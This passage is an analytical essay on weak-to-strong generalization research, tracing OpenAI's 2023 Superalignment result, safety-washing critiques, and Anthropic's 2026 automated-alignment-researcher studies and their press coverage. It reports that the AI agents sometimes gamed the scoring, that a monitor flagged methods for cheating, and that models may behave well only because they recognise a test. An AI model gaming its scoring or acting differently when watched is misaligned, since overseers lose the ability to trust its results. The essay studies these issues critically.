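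*When Agents Collude* (2026) uses measures closer to Hagendorff's concern. A weaker model trained for honesty supervises a stronger one by correcting, word by word, the stronger model's own attempts at a task. The tests then put the stronger model under pressure and record whether it takes a harmful action, whether it reports that action deceptively, and whether it persists under follow-up questions. PGR does not measure how a model behaves when it has something to hide.

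### The safety-washing charge

Ren and colleagues define safetywashing as misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety, and they allow that it can be unintentional. Their paper, which appeared seven months after OpenAI's result, contains the fullest version of this charge. Hendrycks, who welcomed OpenAI's experiment, contributed the idea for the paper.

Ren and colleagues tested the charge by checking how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow general ability. If the two rise together, a developer can improve its "safety" score just by building a bigger model. Two datasets used to study scalable oversight had correlations of 77.7% and 88.8% with general ability, higher than the 67.5% average correlation among ordinary capability benchmarks. They concluded that many methods developed on such datasets tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

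Ren and colleagues did not assess PGR, and their statistical argument applies poorly to it. A more capable student usually has a higher ceiling as well as a higher score, so PGR does not rise automatically with ability. In the chess experiments, it fell as the student models got larger. Ren and colleagues recommend measures that, like PGR, control for capability.

Their broader argument fits better. A technique that raises PGR gets more correct answers out of a model, which would help any developer with poor training labels, even one with no interest in safety. Burns and colleagues thought that some usefulness today was a sign of being on the right track, and suggested using GPT-3-level supervision to make GPT-4 follow instructions. They also warned that alignment researchers often prioritize being useful now over studying a setup that resembles the future problem. The technique counts as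 safety research only if people can use it to elicit judgments about safety, and the results were weakest on the preference data, which came closest to such judgments.

Ren and colleagues describe three ways safetywashing happens, and each applies here to some extent. First, work from a safety team tends to count as safety research by default, and this paper came from a team called Superalignment. Second, researchers may describe their work as safety research to win grants, and OpenAI was offering $10 million in grants, with weak-to-strong generalization first on its list. Third, a company may present progress in capability as progress in safety to look responsible.

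The charge of overstatement is the easiest to support, and it does not depend on any of these motives. Burns and colleagues did not say in the opening of the blog post that their main claim held only for language tasks, and they used the word "control" there when they had measured ability. The word "control" was more misleading than the omission, because a reader could reasonably have thought the experiments tested whether a model would obey.

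Leike's posts on Twitter gave a very different impression, and it is hard to read them as an attempt to persuade people that OpenAI had the problem under control. He wrote that after naive training, large models generally did better than their weak supervisors, "but not by much", and concluded that "RLHF won't scale". He then called the improvement from a simple technique "great news", because researchers could now make measurable progress. His summary of naive training was, if anything, harsher than the language results justified, and his conclusion about RLHF was firmer than the paper's.

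The charge that OpenAI was reassuring the public for its own benefit needs evidence about the company as well as the paper. The best evidence is that people familiar with the team later said it never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly pledged. This supports the view that OpenAI promised more for safety than it was willing to provide. It doesn't show that the researchers wrote the paper to hide that gap, and their repeated warnings about RLHF, the method behind OpenAI's own product, are evidence that they didn't.

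## How the result and its score were used from 2024 to 2026

Three of the 2023 paper's coauthors continued to cite its result or use its score after OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the result as a reason for hope. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner moved to the rival company Anthropic, where they used the score, performance gap recovered (PGR), to grade AI agents doing alignment research. OpenAI left the result out of its main later statements on safety.

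### Later citations of the result

Aschenbrenner discussed the experiments again in June 2024 in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that generalization gets a supervisor across "some (but certainly not all)" of the intelligence gap, and that "in simple settings there's a lot you can do to improve it". He added that he might be biased because he had helped introduce the idea.

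This is closer to the paper than "most of GPT-4's capabilities", the blog post's phrase that he repeated on his own website. "Some" is true of chess and preference data as well as the language tasks. "Intelligence gap" is less precise. The researchers measured a gap in test accuracy, mostly on questions with two possible answers, and nobody knows how accuracy on those questions translates into intelligence.

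Aschenbrenner also hoped that generalization would help with "qualitatively" superhuman models, where he expected less from AI-assisted oversight. His example was a model that invents quantum physics while its supervisors understand only Newtonian physics. The experiments offer very little evidence about this case, because GPT-4's training data probably included human answers to questions much like those in the test.

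The chapter is not reassuring overall. Aschenbrenner wrote that RLHF "will predictably break down" as systems get smarter and that failure could be catastrophic. The paper's abstract is less firm about RLHF, using "may" rather than "will." But he called himself "incredibly bullish" on the problem's technical tractability, partly because deep learning often generalizes in harmless ways. He warned against extrapolating from current models to vastly superhuman ones only in a footnote, while the paper discusses that concern at length.

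OpenAI did not use the result in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), a statement of its safety principles. In the section on methods that scale, where weak-to-strong generalization would naturally belong, it cited AI-written critiques, GPT-4's work on content moderation, and using a reasoning model's own abilities to improve its alignment. OpenAI wrote that it believed greater intelligence could help align superintelligence, "but it's not yet proven". It also raised the possibility of keeping "a favorable balance" between the strength of the training signal and the model being trained, whereas the 2023 experiments had deliberately studied an unfavorable one.

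In *AI progress and recommendations*, published that November, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them", and that this would take more technical work. It did not mention the 2023 result there either, or in its February 2026 announcement of funding for outside researchers. Both texts are short and general, and both of the team's leaders had left, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI had lost interest in the method. But OpenAI was not using the result to reassure readers in these statements.

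Researchers outside OpenAI have described the finding with more restraint. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a paper on whether different safety methods might fail together, says Burns and colleagues found empirical evidence for the effect, "albeit not across all tasks". That summary is fair but slightly harsh, since students usually beat their supervisors at least slightly, even where they recovered almost none of the performance gap. The paper says the safety benefit depends on a weak system's oversight working "reliably", which the 2023 methods did not achieve.

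In *Alignment is not solved*, a post in his newsletter, Leike wrote that aligning superintelligence remained an unsolved problem. He also reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", whose answers are difficult to judge, despite months of work in 2025. Automated alignment research is such a task, but Leike thought it might be able to start because researchers had found ways to measure progress in several areas. He named three areas where they could measure it with PGR, including weak-to-strong generalization.

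Aschenbrenner had called trustworthy metrics for superalignment "surprisingly difficult" to get. PGR is trustworthy only where someone has the correct answers, so researchers can use it to automate work on the stand-in problem before anyone knows how well that problem represents the real one.

### The April 2026 experiment

In April 2026, Wen and colleagues, including Leike and Kirchner, tested whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. They ran nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, in parallel. Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings, a place to store code and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions the agent submitted. Each started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents then chose their own ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try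 next.

The supervisor was a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen base model with four billion. The models had to pick the better of two chat replies, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days and 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

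A PGR of 0.97 means the student performed almost as well as the same model trained on correct labels. In 2023, naive fine-tuning on preference data usually recovered about 10% of the gap. The agents had not necessarily solved OpenAI's version of the problem, because the data and models were different and the rules were looser. Wen and colleagues allowed any way of eliciting the strong model's abilities, "with or without leveraging generalization". Several of the best methods relied heavily on the strong model's own judgments or internal features and used the weak labels partly as a guide.

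One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's internal features for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones. It then adjusted the model so that its preferences were confident and stayed the same when the two replies swapped places. The weak labels helped choose and weight the training examples, and determined which end of the direction meant "better". The method is useful for eliciting knowledge, but it is a weaker test than the 2023 setup of what happens when a model simply learns from a poor supervisor.

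The comparison with people is also uneven. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the researchers' code. Still, the experiment is good evidence that agents can cheaply find methods that score much better than a reasonable human baseline.

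Wen and colleagues identified a problem with the 0.97 score. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, the data that researchers use to choose between methods. When someone tries many methods and keeps the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The agents also sometimes gamed the scoring, and Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

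### How far the methods carried over

A fairer test is to try a method on problems it was not developed for. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and judging whether code was correct. They retuned the settings but left the methods unchanged.

| Method | PGR on math | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
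| Another high-scoring method | 0.75 | Worse than the supervisor |

The score of 0.47 was still about twice what the best human-tuned method achieved on code. The method that failed on code relied on answers the strong model gave before any training, which were much worse for code than for math.

These results make it unlikely that the agents' best method worked only because of the particular dataset used. But Wen and colleagues found that some tricks that scored well on math and code by exploiting patterns in the data also passed tests on items from a different source. They recommended developing methods on several datasets at once, then testing them on new ones.

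The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which replies people found helpful. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This method first asks the untrained strong model which reply it prefers, using several different prompts. It then estimates how reliable the weak supervisor is on each kind of item and combines the two opinions with Bayes' rule:

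probability that A is better ∝ (chance of this weak label if A is better) × (strong model's initial probability for A)

Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, while the supervisor picks B and is right 60% of the time on such items. The weight for A is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, and the weight for B is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The combined probability for A is 0.28 ÷ 0.46, or about 61%, so the combined label favors A even though the supervisor picked B. The student trains on the combined labels, and its predictions then help correct those labels twice more.

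In the production test, the strong model's initial preferences were too slight for this to work, so the method added little to the weak labels. If the strong model had given A only 52%, the combined probability would have been about 42%, and the supervisor's choice would have stood.

Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited those preferences badly. They had asked only for a single-letter choice, and reasoning before the answer might have given a clearer signal. That is plausible, but the result also resembles OpenAI's in 2023, when the confidence loss failed on ChatGPT preference data. Both techniques let the strong model's opinion override a weak label, so both depend on that opinion being reliable.

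### How the April study reached readers

Wen and colleagues wrote at the top of their technical post that the agents "outperform human researchers" and that automating this kind of research was "already practical". Anthropic was more cautious about what the result meant on its news page, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), writing that it was "certainly not a sign that frontier AI models are now general-purpose alignment scientists". It explained that it had chosen a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective score to improve.

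But the news page was wrong about the production test, or at least inconsistent with the technical post. Anthropic wrote that it had tried the agents' "most effective method" on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues wrote that they tried the method based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. They reported no production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The Decoder repeated this in *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, whose full headline adds that the results then "vanished in production". The headline overstates the failure of one method to produce a measurable gain in one trial. If the technical post names that method correctly, nobody has reported a trial of the best method. The article itself was better than the headline. It gave the size of the models and the gain of 0.5 points, and noted that Anthropic had tried only one simple way of reading the model's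 preferences.

Jack Clark also wrote in *Import AI 454* that the most effective method had failed on Sonnet 4. Clark cofounded Anthropic, so his newsletter is not independent coverage. He labeled the failure "Doesn't generalize", which is too sweeping given the score of 0.94 on math. He called the study a "very early sign" that AI research could be automated, then imagined the expansion of "an entire machine civilization". OpenAI's 2023 question of whether weak supervisors can get good behavior from strong models had become mainly a test problem for automated research.

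The cryptocurrency site Blockchain.News gave the most misleading account of the score. In *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task*, Jengar (2026) wrote that Claude had achieved a "97% success rate" on a safety benchmark, against 23% for humans. A reader would reasonably take this to mean that Claude got 97 of every 100 items right, but the percentages are PGR scores of 0.97 and 0.23. Neither of Anthropic's texts gives the underlying accuracies. In an invented example with a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a PGR of 0.23 means 66.9% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 means 89.1%.

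The "4x" claim is easier to defend, because both scores used the same models and data. The gain over the supervisor was about 4.2 times as large with the agents' method. That does not show that the agents worked at "roughly four times the effectiveness of human researchers", as Jengar wrote, because they had many more hours and a freer task. Further down, Jengar named the measure correctly and reported the weaker result on code, the failed production test and the attempts to game the scoring.

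The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, listed the study in its monitor of AI incidents. The entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), correctly describes 97% as a share of the performance gap. Its summary mentions the gaming but omits the production test. The OECD marks the summary as AI-generated and not its official view. The entry's title also overgeneralizes by calling one task "alignment research".

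### The August 2026 follow-up

Anthropic's next study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), measured how models behave. Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. For each kind of behavior, they tried to improve scores on three to five public benchmarks at once, and they could not copy answers from a more capable model.

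Chen and colleagues scored each benchmark by "safety headroom closed", which resembles PGR but uses different end points:

headroom closed = (trained score − untrained score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained score)

PGR measures progress from the weak supervisor's score to a ceiling model's score, while headroom closed measures it from the student model's score before training to a perfect score. Suppose a student scores 70% before training on weak labels, its supervisor scores 60%, and the ceiling model scores 90%. If training lowers the student's score to 65%, its PGR is still positive, at 5 ÷ 30, or about 17%. The headroom closed is −5 ÷ 30, or about −17%, which reflects the drop. PGR had this problem with some students in OpenAI's chess experiments.

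The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%. If a method makes no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

The best methods closed from 26% of the headroom (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in math, general knowledge or following instructions. They then ran checks that PGR does not require. For each of the ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations meant to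 provoke bad behavior. The trained models got better average scores than the untrained ones for almost every combination of failure and conversation length.

This partly answers the objection that PGR measures ability rather than intent, since a model can know the right answer and still deceive or flatter. But a model could also behave well on these tests because it recognizes that it is being tested. The study also had no weak supervisor. Chen and colleagues chose problems where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works", and contrasted them with tasks that people find hard to supervise. The study provides more evidence about conduct than the 2023 paper did, but almost none about supervision by people who can't judge the answers.

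Anthropic's public summary first compared automated researchers with people on deception, where the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages six people's proposals. Anthropic also wrote that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal. If that method was the one that closed 82%, the best human proposal closed about 68%, a much smaller difference than the one between 85% and 20%.

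The 28 human participants had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts for a typical failure. Chen and colleagues say that this biases the agents' score upward and that they do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's public summary includes the warning about revision immediately after the claim, but not the one about taking the best of many attempts.

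Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to one AI system aligning its successor than the 2023 experiments were. But Sonnet 5 chose the data using the same kind of Petri audit that produced the 65% figure, so part of the gain may be specific to the audit.

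Anthropic described the winning data as "roughly 15,000 times more efficient" than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues compared the data with other developers' published methods, which had used about 125 to 580 times as many examples. They cautioned that the finding covered only ten failures and did not directly apply to overall alignment. A production procedure must handle many more kinds of behavior, so the 15,000-fold ratio compares efficiency at two different tasks.

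Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of the 1,601 attempted methods that a monitor flagged for cheating. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, a stage that OpenAI's experiments had also left out.

### The 2023 and 2026 presentations compared

| | December 2023 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measured | How much of GPT-4's accuracy a small model's labels brought out | The same kind of share for a much smaller student, as a grade for AI agents' research |
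| What the headline figure left out | It applied to language tasks and needed the confidence loss | It came from one dataset after unlimited scoring attempts |
| Where the caveats stood | In full in the paper, in part below the blog post's main claim | The production test in both texts, the problem with the test set only in the technical post |
| What the press did with them | Missed the failure on preference data | Usually reported the failed production test, once in a headline |

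The biggest improvement was in how often reports mentioned negative results. None of the nine reports on the 2023 experiment mentioned the failure on preference data. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that a method had brought no significant gain on Claude Sonnet 4, and The Decoder, Jengar and Clark all reported this. Anthropic had named a product that readers knew, given the failure its own paragraph and explained why it mattered, while OpenAI had given its failure half a sentence. There are few reports from 2026, but the contrast suggests that where a caveat appears and how it is worded matter as much as whether it is included.

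In each year, reporters copied an error from a single source. MIT Technology Review misread PGR, which made GPT-4's improvement look larger than it was. Anthropic apparently misstated which method it had tried, which made its own result look worse.

The scores were also easy to misread in both years. "20% to 70% better than GPT-2" and "97% success rate" both replace a share of a gap with a more familiar measure. Anthropic had explained PGR in plain words on its news page, which OpenAI had not done in its blog post, but people still misread the score.

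Caveats about how the experiment differed from the real problem became less prominent between 2023 and 2026. Burns and colleagues had warned that imitation of human errors and pretraining leakage could make their setup look too favorable. Wen and colleagues partly addressed leakage by choosing data that a model could not solve just by remembering its pretraining text, but neither they nor Anthropic, on its news page, mentioned imitation. They wrote that the experiment "mirrors" the challenge of supervising smarter AI, whereas the 2023 paper had described at length how its setup differed from that challenge.
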